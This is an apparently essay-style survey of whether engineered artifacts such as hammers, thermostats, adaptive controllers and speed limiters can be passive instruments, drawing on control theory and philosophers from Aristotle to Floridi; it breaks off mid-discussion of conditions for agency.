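# Can machines be passive instruments? Agency, adaptation and predictability in engineered artifacts

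## What passive, adaptive and goal-directed mean for a machine

An artifact is something people make intentionally for a purpose. Artifacts such as hammers, clocks, thermostats and autopilots differ greatly in how much they do by themselves. A hammer moves when someone swings it. An autopilot measures the aircraft's heading and corrects it, and some autopilots also revise their own settings as the aircraft climbs or speeds up. People tend to call machines like the hammer passive. They usually also believe that a passive machine is a mere instrument without agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and that it is easier to predict and control than a machine that adjusts itself. Both beliefs are plausible, but they are hard to assess without a clear definition of "passive".

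According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, philosophers usually assume that an artifact is an object someone produced intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. The first condition excludes wood shavings, the second excludes a stick thrown for a dog, and the third excludes the scraps of a sheet of paper that someone tore up for no particular reason. All of these conditions have borderline cases. A garden path that people wear down just by walking to the vegetable bed can be identical to one they made deliberately. The anthropologist Dan Sperber counts most domesticated plants and animals as "biological artifacts", and concludes that "artifact" has no useful theoretical definition.

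Hammers and thermostats are clear cases of artifacts, so the definition's vagueness matters little here. But Sperber's animals raise a further problem. If a sheepdog is an artifact, then some artifacts clearly pursue goals, and we cannot tell from the definition alone whether machines do. The purpose in the definition is the maker's, and whether the artifact itself works towards anything once it is running is a separate question.

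### Four questions inside one word

Someone who calls a machine passive may mean that it has no energy of its own, senses nothing, responds by a fixed rule, or pursues no goal. A machine can be passive in one sense but not in the others.

A hammer is passive in every sense. All the energy in its blow comes from the arm. A wind-up clock is less passive, because its spring stores energy from an earlier winding and releases it without another push. But the clock can't sense the time of day. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James repeats a remark by the German writer Liebmann that nobody supposes clockwork notices it is running too fast and tries to correct itself. A bad clock obeys the same mechanical laws as the best chronometer.

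A thermostat measures the temperature of the room and turns the heater on or off accordingly. This is feedback, which means measuring a result and using the measurement to correct the next action. Although the thermostat responds to temperature, it follows the same rule in its tenth winter as in its first. It is therefore a fixed-rule system, one whose mapping from inputs to outputs does not change in use.

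An adaptive system changes its own control rule. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the engineering use of "adaptive" to a 1957 definition by Drenick and Shahbender, under which an adaptive control system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters toward better performance. The parameters are the numbers in the rule, such as how much extra heat to supply for each degree of error. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1987) describes the usual construction as two loops. The inner loop is an ordinary feedback controller attached to the process. The outer loop estimates the process's characteristics from its response and uses the estimate to recalculate the inner controller's parameters. A controller of this kind is called self-tuning.

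An early version of the outer loop, which Whitaker and colleagues developed in 1958 and which engineers came to know as the MIT rule, fits on one line:

dθ/dt = −k · e · (∂e/∂θ)

Here θ is the parameter, e is the gap between the actual output of the process and the desired output given by a reference model, and k sets the speed of adjustment. The derivative ∂e/∂θ measures how the gap changes when the parameter changes. The rule therefore moves the parameter in the direction that shrinks the gap, and moves it faster when the gap is large. The demand for such methods came from aviation, because high-performance aircraft meet such a wide range of conditions that one set of constants may suit only a small part of it. More generally, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) write in *Adaptive Control* that engineers want these methods when the characteristics of a process are unknown or vary with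 time. One of their worked applications is a furnace for drying phosphate.

The four questions have the same answers for a learning robot as for the self-tuning controller, even though the robot looks like a very different machine. Such a robot might try various ways of gripping a cup, receive a score for each attempt, and revise the numbers that turn its camera images into movements. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that in the early 1990s researchers identified strong ties between adaptive control and reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system improves by trial and score. The robot usually has far more numbers to revise than the controller, and far more ways to reach its goal.

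| Machine | Energy of its own? | Senses? | Changes its rule in use? | Works towards a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | No | No | No | No |
| Wind-up clock | Yes, in the spring | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, if the heater and its fuel count as part of it | Yes | No | Yes, a set temperature |
| Self-tuning controller | Yes, with the same proviso | Yes | Yes, a few parameters | Yes, a set value |
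| Learning robot | Yes | Yes | Yes, many parameters | Yes, whatever earns the score |

An artifact can have some of the four properties in the table without the others, so they aren't successive levels, though the table makes them look that way. A float valve in a cistern has no energy source, since the water lifts the float, but it senses the water level and holds it steady. An artifact can also change in use without having the other properties. A stone used as a hammer soon wears into a sphere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions in another context, which changes how it strikes. But the stone isn't adapting, because nothing measures how well it hammers or steers the wear towards better hammering.

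The line between fixed and adaptive is partly a matter of convenience. Åström describes an auto-tuner that runs a short experiment on the process when an operator asks for one, then sets its parameters from the outcome. It adapts for a few minutes, then follows a fixed rule for months. Much later, *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2020) listed gain scheduling as a further case, in which the controller changes its parameters according to a direct measurement of its surroundings, as an autopilot might look up its settings by airspeed. If the look-up table never changes, one can just as well call the system a single fixed rule with an extra input. Annaswamy and Fradkov report many rival definitions in the late 1950s, which differed over what was adapting, to what, on what time-scale, and from whose viewpoint.

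The last column uses "goal" in its weakest sense, in which a system is goal-directed if it tends to the same result from different starting points and despite disturbances. The thermostat qualifies, although a person set its target of 20 °C, and philosophers disagree over whether agency requires a goal that is the system's own. Ferreira (2026) notes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that feedback explains how a system regulates itself towards a target but not how that target became the active one. Control engineers use "passivity" more narrowly, for a system that never gives out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has taken in.

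### The classification of 1943

The most influential attempt to sort these properties is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a seven-page essay by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer. It proposed classifying an object's behavior only by its inputs and outputs, and using the same classes for machines and animals. According to the historian Andrew Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, then a new field that studied complex systems.

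They first divide behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active when the object supplies the energy in its output, even if it took that energy from elsewhere and stored it. In passive behaviour the energy either comes straight from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone, or stays outside the object throughout, as in their example of a soaring bird, which controls the energy of the wind without supplying any. On this test a bare thermostat switch would seem to be passive too, because it controls a current that it does not produce. But if the object is taken to include the boiler and fuel tank as well as the switch, its behaviour is active.

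They then divide active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted by an observer as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they reject the idea that all machines are purposeful and give good counterexamples. Engineers design a roulette wheel to behave without purpose. A clock has a designer with a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend towards a final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose in someone's hands, but it can equally well fire at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it works.

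Purposeful behaviour divides again, according to whether signals from the goal modify the action while it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any nerve signal to alter the strike, whereas the torpedo corrects itself continuously. The essay is a little unclear here, because it also suggests that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback from the goal. The likeliest reading is that the snake needs a signal from the frog at some point, but not during the strike. Continuous correction helps most when the target moves, but it can also cause a machine to fail. A badly damped machine that steers towards a moving light can overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and swing more and more widely until it misses.

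The final division is based on whether the object itself predicts, and to what order. An amoeba makes no prediction and just follows the source that attracts it. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, which the essay calls first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target needs second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the stone and the target. Shooting with a sling or a bow needs a still higher order.

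The scheme has two gaps. It subdivides only active behaviour, so a soaring bird, which counts as passive, cannot be classed as purposeful even when it is plainly searching a field for food. It also has no class for a system that changes its own rule. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention learning only in passing, when they guess that a robot built with the materials of their day would have a rudimentary form of it. They acknowledge that each division arbitrarily singles out one interesting feature and that the criteria do not match one another. Perhaps their most useful remark on control comes near the end, where they say that purpose, as they define it, is not opposed to determinism. A homing torpedo can be as deterministic as a clock, so a goal-directed machine can be hard to predict without any indeterminism in its mechanism.

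### Predicting the path, the result and the limits

The cat's prediction is about the mouse. People who work with machines need predictions about the machine, and "predictable" covers several different achievements.

James's classic illustration compares iron filings with Romeo. Filings scattered on a table fly straight to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever because nothing leads them round its edge. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet if nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way round. With the filings, James writes, "the path is fixed; whether it reaches the end depends on accidents", whereas Romeo's end is fixed and his path varies. James also contrasts air bubbles rising through water, which lodge under an upturned jar, with a frog, which swims back down and out under the rim.

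Predicting a system's path means saying which steps it will take, which requires knowing its starting position and every obstacle. Someone who knows where the magnet, the filings and the card are can do this for the filings. Predicting the result means saying where the system will end up without knowing the steps. This requires knowing the system's goal and having some assurance that it has the means to reach it. An acquaintance of Romeo's can predict where he will end up without knowing whether he will use a ladder, but the prediction will fail if the wall is too high for him to get over.

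James offered the contrast as a test of mind, and took the pursuit of ends with a choice of means as the mark of mentality. He added that digestion and plant growth have useful results that may come from blind mechanism. A target-seeking torpedo makes the test look even weaker, because it varies its course to reach a fixed end. The contrast works much better as a description of what an observer can and cannot predict.

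James does not discuss another kind of prediction, which is predicting a system's limits. This means saying what the system will never do, without knowing its steps or where it will end up. For example, we can predict that a tethered goat will not eat cabbages beyond its reach, even if we cannot predict where it will be standing at noon. Fuses, mechanical end-stops and the bolts that hold a robot arm to the floor all support predictions of this kind. Such predictions depend on the constraint holding, and hardly at all on understanding the system it constrains. For safety, they are often the only kind that people need.

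### A heater with and without a thermostat

A small calculation shows how these predictions trade against each other. Suppose that a house loses 200 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and that the outdoor temperature wanders between 0 and 10 °C. Once the temperatures have settled, the heat going in equals the heat going out:

power = 200 × (indoor temperature − outdoor temperature)

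A plain heater might give a constant 3,000 watts. If the room loses 200 watts for each degree it is warmer than outdoors, the heater keeps it 3,000 ÷ 200 = 15 degrees warmer. The room is then between 15 and 25 °C when the outdoor temperature is between 0 and 10 °C. The owner knows exactly how much power the heater will draw, but only roughly how warm the room will be.

With a thermostat set to 20 °C, the room has to be 20 degrees warmer than outdoors on the coldest days and 10 degrees warmer on the mildest, which takes 4,000 and 2,000 watts respectively. The owner now knows the temperature but only roughly how much power the heater will use. If the thermostat simply switches a 5,000-watt heater on and off, those figures are averages, and the heater runs 80 per cent of the time in the coldest weather and 40 per cent in the mildest. Predicting the minute it will next switch on would require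 knowing about every draught and every opened door.

Feedback has moved the uncertainty from the room's temperature to the heater's power without removing any of it. At 200 watts a degree, a ten-degree variation in the weather changes the heat that the house needs by 2,000 watts, and this swing has to appear in the room's temperature, the heater's power or both. A gentler controller might supply 3,000 watts when the room is at 20 °C, with 1,800 watts more for each degree below that and 1,800 less for each degree above. The room would then vary only between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, and the power between 3,900 and 2,100 watts. The one degree of variation indoors accounts for 200 watts of the swing, and the heater for the other 1,800. A stronger or weaker correction would split the same 2,000 watts differently.

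Whatever the weather, the plain heater never draws more than 3,000 watts and the switched one never more than 5,000. But the steady temperature the thermostat maintains is less secure than it looks. If a window is left open, the house might lose 400 watts for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. With the plain heater, the room then falls to between 7.5 and 17.5 °C, and the owner soon looks for the cause. With the thermostat and its 5,000-watt heater, the room stays at 20 °C as long as it is at least 7.5 °C outside, and the only sign of the open window is higher electricity use on the meter. In colder weather, the room cools even with the heater at full power, reaching 12.5 °C when it is 0 °C outside.

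After the window opened, a self-tuning controller would also raise its estimate of the heat loss above 200 watts per degree and change how hard it drives the heater for a given error. The power would then depend on conditions over the preceding hours or days as well as on the dial setting and the two current temperatures, so somebody who knew only those three values could not work it out.

A plain heater doesn't sense anything or pursue a goal, and its owner can predict its power but not its effect on the room. It remains an open question whether an artifact can lack agency altogether, so that whatever it brings about traces back to the people who made it and use it. It is also unclear whether lacking agency makes an artifact predictable, and if so, whether this applies to its path, its result or its limits.

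## Philosophical arguments on whether tools only transmit their users' agency

Everyone in this dispute accepts that technologies do things, as when scissors cut or shirts block the sun. Arnold and Pearce (2016), in *Are Technologies Innocent?*, begin with that concession when they set out what they call the passive instrument argument, that whatever a technology does is entirely attributable to human agency, so the technology itself is innocent. If a technology also acts in some way of its own, whether to hold it to account is at least an open question.

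Slowing cars outside a school is a good test case. The council could lay a speed bump, which has no energy source, senses nothing and never changes its rule. Or it could require cars to carry an adaptive speed limiter, which compares the car's speed with the legal limit and cuts engine power as the car approaches that limit. Suppose the limiter also records how far the car overshoots and uses the record to revise how early and how hard it cuts power. After a winter on different hills, two limiters that were identical when they left the factory would behave differently.

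Saying that a speed bump "does something" to traffic is ambiguous. The bump influences drivers if they see it ahead and slow down. It contributes causally to an outcome that would have been different without it, as when a car hits it at speed and breaks a spring. It has agency if it steers outcomes towards a goal, and it bears responsibility if we can sensibly praise or blame it for what happened. Most of the arguments start from good evidence of influence or causal contribution. Philosophers dispute whether anything about agency or responsibility follows from that evidence.

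### Pitt and the slogan about guns

Although the instrument view is common outside philosophy, philosophers rarely defend it explicitly. The philosopher Heyndels cites one clear exception, Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014). Pitt first saw the slogan in the late 1970s on a bumper sticker from the National Rifle Association, the American gun owners' lobby. He finds it partly right and partly wrong, because a gun does nothing by itself but people rarely kill with their bare hands. He concludes that people do the killing, using guns, knives, cars and poison.

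Pitt's main argument is about values rather than agency. He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. His test case comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who claimed that Robert Moses, a planner of roads and parks in New York, wanted to keep poor and Black residents away from the beaches and so had the bridges over the Long Island parkways built too low for buses. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's point doesn't depend on it. He imagines a drawing of one of the bridges and asks where in it we could find the racism. We could point to the clearance figure, but the drawing has many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks any of them as a prejudice. The finished bridge likewise contains only bricks, stones and similar materials.

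Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. An artifact contains values in a non-trivial sense only if we can identify them empirically from the artifact.
2. We cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. So artifacts contain values only in a trivial sense, or not at all.

Pitt also argues that even if artifacts did contain values, picking out one of them as the artifact's value would be arbitrary. Many people make decisions during design, production and marketing, and each decision involves values.

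Miller rejects both premises. Against the first, Miller argues that an artifact can embody a value even if nobody can detect it. Some city benches have high bars between the seats to stop homeless people from lying down, and they work better because most passers-by don't notice what the bars are for. Against the second, Miller proposes that an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The speed bump easily passes this test, since it is hard to think of another reason to build a ridge across a road outside a school. The bridges are a less clear case, because low bridges might have been cheaper to build.

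Miller seems to have the stronger argument about values, but it does little to weaken the instrument view of agency. If the speed bump embodies a concern for children's safety, that concern still belongs to the people who ordered the bump. A painted warning sign could embody the same concern, and nobody would call the sign an agent.

Pitt comes closer to the question of agency in his example of a car whose brakes fail as a child runs into the road. He argues that either the owner neglected the brakes or someone made, fitted or inspected them badly, so a person is responsible in both cases. That covers most brake failures, but it assumes that some person is at fault whenever a machine does harm. The adaptive limiter might cut the power at a bad moment because of settings that it reached over the winter and that nobody chose, even though its makers and the driver all followed good practice.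 In that case, perhaps no person deserves blame. It still wouldn't follow that the limiter does, because something can cause harm without deserving blame, as lightning does when it starts a fire.

### Latour's speed bump and the pothole

The French anthropologist and philosopher Bruno Latour took almost the opposite view to Pitt's. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) illustrates this view with a rule that cars should go slowly through a crowded neighbourhood. Drivers may slow down because a police officer signals them to, because they read a sign, or because a speed bump forces them to. Latour says the officer and the bump carry the same "program of action", and he calls anything that carries one an agent or "actant". *Artifacts as Social Agents* (Brey, 2005) gives another of his examples, the heavy weight attached to a hotel key, which gets guests to leave the key at reception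 when they go out.

We can set out the argument as follows:

1. A police officer who makes cars slow down is acting.
2. A speed bump makes cars slow down in accordance with the same rule.
3. The officer depends on other people and things to do this, just as the bump does.
4. So we have no good reason to call the officer an actor and the bump a mere instrument.

The third premise is the radical one. When a driver fastens a seat belt, Latour credits the warning light, its engineers and the police as well as the driver. Brey explains that, on this account, action belongs to a whole network, and naming one member as the actor is a matter of emphasis. Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018), in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts*, report that Latour likewise holds both the gun and the shooter responsible for a killing, because neither could have carried it out without the other.

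But this shows only that both were causally necessary. A match won't light without oxygen, but we don't conclude that the oxygen shares the arsonist's guilt. The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because the officer and the bump bring about the same result in different ways. The officer can wave an ambulance through, while the bump jolts every vehicle. Brey adds that we can reason with a person, but can only build, alter or remove a speed bump. The limiter falls somewhere in between, because its makers could program it to exempt ambulances and its own measurements change how it behaves, but a driver can't reason with it.

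Some of the influence of artifacts also depends on how people interpret them. Brey's earlier essay makes this point about the plain, hard benches in the hallways of Victorian houses, where servants and tradesmen had to wait. The benches marked these people as inferior only because Victorians already thought plain furniture fitting for the lower classes. A speed bump depends less on interpretation, since it jolts even a driver who has no idea what it is. A strip of paint that looks like a bump influences drivers entirely through their beliefs, because it slows only those who take it for a real one.

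In a 2004 paper that Brey discusses, Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson required an agent to have effects and intentionality, which means being directed at something outside itself, but not a mind. A speed bump is an agent on this account because it slows cars and is directed at them by its designers' intention. A pothole also slows cars, but only by accident, so it isn't an agent. Powers and Johnson hold the people who put the intention into the bump, chiefly its designers, responsible for what it does.

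Brey replies that the speed bump has only what the philosopher John Searle calls derived intentionality. Its directedness comes from people's intentions, and it has no beliefs or desires of its own to act on. A car slows down because planners and designers intended cars to slow down there and used a bump to achieve it, not because the bump intended it.

Brey's reply is convincing, and the comparison with the pothole also bears on prediction. Suppose that frost pushes up another road into a ridge with exactly the same shape and hardness as the speed bump. A car that crosses either one at the same speed gets the same jolt. Knowing what the designers intended helps us decide who is responsible for the speed bump, but it doesn't help us predict what the bump will do to a car.

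### Verbeek's four claims

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek builds on Latour but doesn't put people and things on an equal footing. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, find four claims in his work and read the first three as premises for the fourth:

1. Artifacts actively co-shape how people perceive the world and act in it.
2. Humans and technologies no longer exist separately.
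3. Technologies have intentionality.
4. So moral agency is distributed over both humans and artifacts.

Verbeek's examples for the first claim mostly concern side effects. A thermal camera reveals the heat escaping through the wall of a house, but not the true colour of the front door. Revolving doors, which were meant to keep out the wind, also kept out people in wheelchairs. For the third claim he borrows an example from the American philosopher Don Ihde. A fountain pen is slow, which encourages writers to think a sentence through, whereas a word processor encourages them to rewrite. Verbeek concludes that each of these tools has an intentionality, meaning a trajectory that promotes one kind of use.

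Peterson and Spahn accept most of the observations but none of the premises. They point out that a man-made path through an Alpine valley also promotes one kind of use, yet it doesn't perform intentional actions. The second claim, that people and technologies don't exist separately, is false if taken literally, because a solar-powered satellite could outlast the human race by decades. The claim might instead mean that a technology includes the human knowledge of how to operate it, which would disappear with us. But our knowledge of Saturn would disappear too, and nobody thinks that people and Saturn don't exist separately.

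Their objection to the first claim bears most directly on whether machines can be passive instruments. They agree that technologies affect people, often in ways that nobody could foresee, but deny that technologies are active. In their view, the active party is the designer or inventor who decides to produce or sell an artifact, and the artifact's impact is never independent of that decision.

This seems right about revolving doors, but the reason they give would also rule out agency in a sheepdog, whose work depends on the decisions of a breeder and a shepherd. The dog is hardly passive, so dependence on a maker can't rule out agency in a machine either. Bridges, bombs and paths lack agency simply because they don't steer anything towards a goal. The limiter does, so Peterson and Spahn would need a further argument to show that it lacks agency.

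Verbeek replies that his critics have misread him. According to Kroes and Verbeek's summary in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, he claims that technologies are involved in moral agency, not that they are moral agents themselves. He thinks intentionality and freedom result from connections between people and things, so he considers it a mistake to ask whether a gun meets a fixed criterion of agency. In a passage that Miller quotes, Verbeek writes that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman, and that when someone is shot, the agency lies in the person and the gun together.

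Miller doubts that everyone experiences guns in this way. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role and felt no more like a gunman than if it had been a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it made him feel like a superhero, and that he knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept carrying it. These are only two people's recollections, but they suggest that the same kind of object can affect different people very differently.

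Verbeek's answer makes his conclusion harder to refute but less informative. A driver and a speed bump together produce a slow car, and so do a driver and a speed limiter. If the agency lies with the pair in both cases, his account treats the two devices alike. We have to consider each device apart from the driver again to find out what the limiter contributes that the bump doesn't.

### Changing what people can do

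Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers wanted to account for the influence of artifacts without calling them agents. Their central idea, as Peterson and Spahn report it, is the action scheme, which is the set of actions open to a person in a given situation, each more or less attractive. The mobile phone added actions to this set. A speed bump makes driving fast less attractive, while a speed limiter that the driver can't override removes the option. According to Kroes and Verbeek, Illies and Meijers hold that users remain responsible for what they do, and that designers have a "second-order responsibility" for how they change users' options.

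This is probably the clearest account of influence in the debate, because it covers what an artifact changes even when nobody touches it. Illies and Meijers go further and judge whole situations as morally better or worse. One of their principles is that a situation is better if people can do something good in it that they couldn't do otherwise. Peterson and Spahn object that a new source of safe, clean energy would be no improvement if we knew nobody would ever use it. They also think it is a mistake to apply "morally better" to sets of actions. Just as a set of green books isn't itself green, a set of good actions needn't be good.

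The energy example works only because it assumes we know that nobody will use the invention, which designers never know. The council must choose between a bump and a limiter before it knows what drivers will do, so it must compare sets of options, even if only to encourage better driving. Peterson and Spahn could accept this much, since they agree that creating good options can be praiseworthy.

Their other objection, which is more important for the question of agency, is that an artifact doesn't need agency to change people's options. The invention of carbon-fibre yachts gave new options to anyone who wants to sail from Syracuse to Athens, but a storm or a new volcanic island also changes what the sailor can do. Unlike with the storm, somebody decided to build the yacht and can answer for it, and the idea of second-order responsibility is meant to capture this difference. Peterson and Spahn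 reply that creating options is itself an action, so this is just ordinary responsibility, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about words.

Peterson and Spahn hold that artifacts are never moral agents and never bear moral responsibility, but that they sometimes affect the moral evaluation of an action. They call this the weak neutrality thesis. In one example, a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, intending to kill ten million people. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, they die, and if it is empty, nothing happens. The intention and the finger movement are the same in both cases, but anyone who thinks that consequences matter at all will judge the two acts differently. A stronger neutrality thesis, on which artifacts never affect the evaluation of an action, is therefore false. In the milder example of the school street, driving fast over the bump with an injured passenger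 is worse than driving equally fast on a flat road.

One might object that Peterson and Spahn are comparing two situations here, which they told Illies and Meijers not to do. They answer that they are comparing two instances of one general kind of action, pressing the button. This answer seems to work. But under the weak thesis they now grant that artifacts matter to ethics in a great many ways, and deny only that artifacts have agency or responsibility. Their case against responsibility is strong for every artifact they discuss, but their case against agency rests partly on the claim that only designers are active, and the sheepdog example casts doubt on that claim.

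### Criteria that separate the bump from the limiter

Whether a device can adapt makes no difference in any of these accounts, but it does in an influential 2004 article by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, which gives three criteria for being an agent. The system must be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings can act on each other. It must be autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without directly responding to an interaction. It must also be adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, which is the choice of which features to observe.

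The speed bump is interactive in a thin sense, because cars wear it down as it jolts them, but it fails the other two criteria. A limiter with fixed settings isn't adaptable. To the car's owner, the adaptive limiter meets all three criteria if, for example, it revises its settings overnight from the day's record while the car is parked. An engineer who can see all the software can describe the same limiter differently. At her level, the procedure for revising the settings is a rule that never changes, and the settings are data that the rule works on. Under this description, the limiter isn't adaptable and so isn't an agent, although nothing in the car is different.

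On Floridi and Sanders's account, a machine can lose its agency when someone reads its software. This may seem odd, but engineers also draw the line between fixed and adaptive partly for convenience, and Floridi and Sanders at least ask us to state the description we are using. Their levels of abstraction also draw attention to the different things the owner and the engineer can predict. However, the criteria don't measure how well either of them can predict. A limiter that adjusts a single number within narrow bounds meets the adaptability criterion as fully as a robot that revises millions.

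Floridi and Sanders also counted some of these systems as moral agents. In a later chapter, which Kroes and Verbeek summarise, Floridi defends a "mind-less morality" in which artificial agents can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. Brey objects to dropping responsibility. On the usual conception, a moral agent can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, others expect it to behave morally, and it is responsible for what it does. Brey would prefer a new term, such as "quasi-moral agent", for a machine that met only the first two conditions. The limiter doesn't meet the first, because it processes the speed limit only as a number. Brey calls such things "moral factors", a term that covers anything that helps determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. The speed bump and the police officer are intentional moral factors, and the pothole is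 an accidental one.

Johnson, who had called speed bumps agents in the paper with Powers, argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. Brey cites that article to support the view that blaming a machine makes no sense, since it has no free will and can't feel pleasure or pain. Philosophers still disagree about how much feeling matters to moral agency. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a being could act, possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. The limiter still wouldn't qualify as a moral agent on this view, because it doesn't respond to moral reasons.

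A later chapter by Johnson and Merel Noorman is more useful for sorting out the dispute. As Kroes and Verbeek report, it distinguishes three things people mean by an artifact's agency: that it has effects, that it performs a task on someone's behalf, or that it has moral autonomy. Johnson and Noorman accept the first two meanings for artifacts and reject the third. They warn that the second easily misleads because it blurs the difference between delegating a task and delegating responsibility. For example, the speed bump has taken over a task from the police officer but has not taken on any of the officer's duties.

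Arnold and Pearce point out that a computer system prints a file when someone tells it to, but that it also feeds in a new page on an internal trigger, prompts the user about an unknown file type, and will not continue until the user enters a password. They conclude that technology is an actor in human affairs in at least the literal and weakest sense. That conclusion is safe, and it refutes the view that machines only respond to commands. But under the distinctions above, feeding in a page is only an effect, and checking a password is a task that someone delegated, so a defender of the instrument view can still trace both back to people.

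Like a thermostat, the limiter uses feedback to steer an outcome towards a goal, at least in a weak sense, and Johnson and Noorman's list leaves this ability out. The speed bump lacks it, because it delivers the same jolt whether or not the last car slowed down. A limiter with fixed settings also steers in this sense, so the difference doesn't depend on adaptation. Such steering requires neither free will nor responsibility. Whether it amounts to agency depends on whether the goal has to be the machine's own. On that question, some philosophers look for conditions that only living things meet, while others, such as Daniel Dennett, ask whether it is useful to treat the machine as if it had goals.

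### Agreement about agency and agreement about behaviour

Arguments like these can show that an inference fails, often with a single counterexample. The storm example shows that a thing can change people's options without being an agent, and no survey of drivers could refute that. Conceptual arguments can also show that two people mean different things by "agent". Pitt and Latour could accept every measurement made on the school street and still disagree about whether the speed bump acts.

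Conversely, two engineers could agree that neither device is a moral agent but disagree about which would make the street safer. The bump never changes its shape, but some drivers may brake late, swerve round it or take another road. The limiter's settings may drift over the winter while the cars keep reliably to the limit, or drift so far that the limiter cuts the power halfway up a hill. Someone has to analyse the mechanism or watch the traffic to find out which of these happens, and how often.

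Responsibility depends partly on facts of this kind, because it is hard to blame designers for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the real problem is a "control gap", a mismatch between the causal control that an agent exercises and the moral control that it ought to have, and that the debate about artificial agents has paid too much attention to "responsibility gaps". A limiter that has drifted too far may create a control gap. How much control its makers and its driver still have depends on the limiter and the road, not on whether we call the limiter an agent.

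## Whether a made thing can have goals of its own

A speed limiter keeps a car within the legal limit, but a legislature chose that limit and an engineer programmed it in. If the limiter must have a goal of its own to count as an agent, we need to know what it would take for a made thing to have one.

The most common philosophical account of agency rules out machines because they lack minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that this standard conception defines action by intention, and intention by the agent's mental states. But the entry adds that beings incapable of intentional action also seem to show genuine agency. An immune cell may be one of them. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) describes a film from the late 1950s in which a human immune cell chases a zigzagging bacterium among red blood cells, catches it and devours it. According to the Foundation,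 biologists still have no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises.

A thermostat's owner chose its target of 20 °C, whereas nobody chose an immune cell's target. What we can mean by calling an artifact purely passive depends partly on whether that difference matters. If "passive" means only responding to what is done to it, a hammer clearly qualifies. A thermostat senses the room, so it could be passive only in the sense that it has no goals of its own. The hardest case is robots that biologists build from living cells, because they have their own energy and respond to their surroundings.

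### Things that keep themselves going

Aristotle thought that natural things have their origin in themselves, while crafted things have theirs in the maker, who has their form in mind beforehand. In the *Physics* he borrows an example from the sophist Antiphon. If someone buried a wooden bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed, because the power to grow belongs to the wood and not to the form the carpenter gave it. Aristotle also doubted that artifacts are substances, the independent things on which everything else depends, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he suggests different reasons in different places.

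Kant compared a watch with an organism in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). One wheel in a watch moves another but doesn't produce it, and the watch can't replace a missing part, repair itself or make more watches. A tree grows its leaves, and the leaves in turn keep the tree alive. Kant held that we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, without ever establishing that nature really contains any.

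*Organisms ≠ Machines*, a 2013 paper by the philosopher Daniel Nicholson, restated the contrast for modern biology. Nicholson accepts that machines and organisms both serve purposes, but he argues that a machine works for the benefit of its maker or user, as a watch does when it keeps good time, while an organism works to keep itself in existence.

None of this gives us a way to check a doubtful case. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde tried to provide one by proposing three conditions that are each necessary for agency and together sufficient.

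The first condition is individuality, which means that a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer to draw the line. We can call a desk, a lamp and a pen a "workplace", but we group them only for our convenience. A clock's parts are physically connected, but what belongs to it *as a clock* still depends on someone's interest in telling the time. Barandiaran and colleagues take this point from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who said that an organism owns its identity, while an artifact has the identity people give it. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

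They call the second condition interactional asymmetry, and it requires the system to be the one that changes the terms of its dealings with the environment. They write it like this:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

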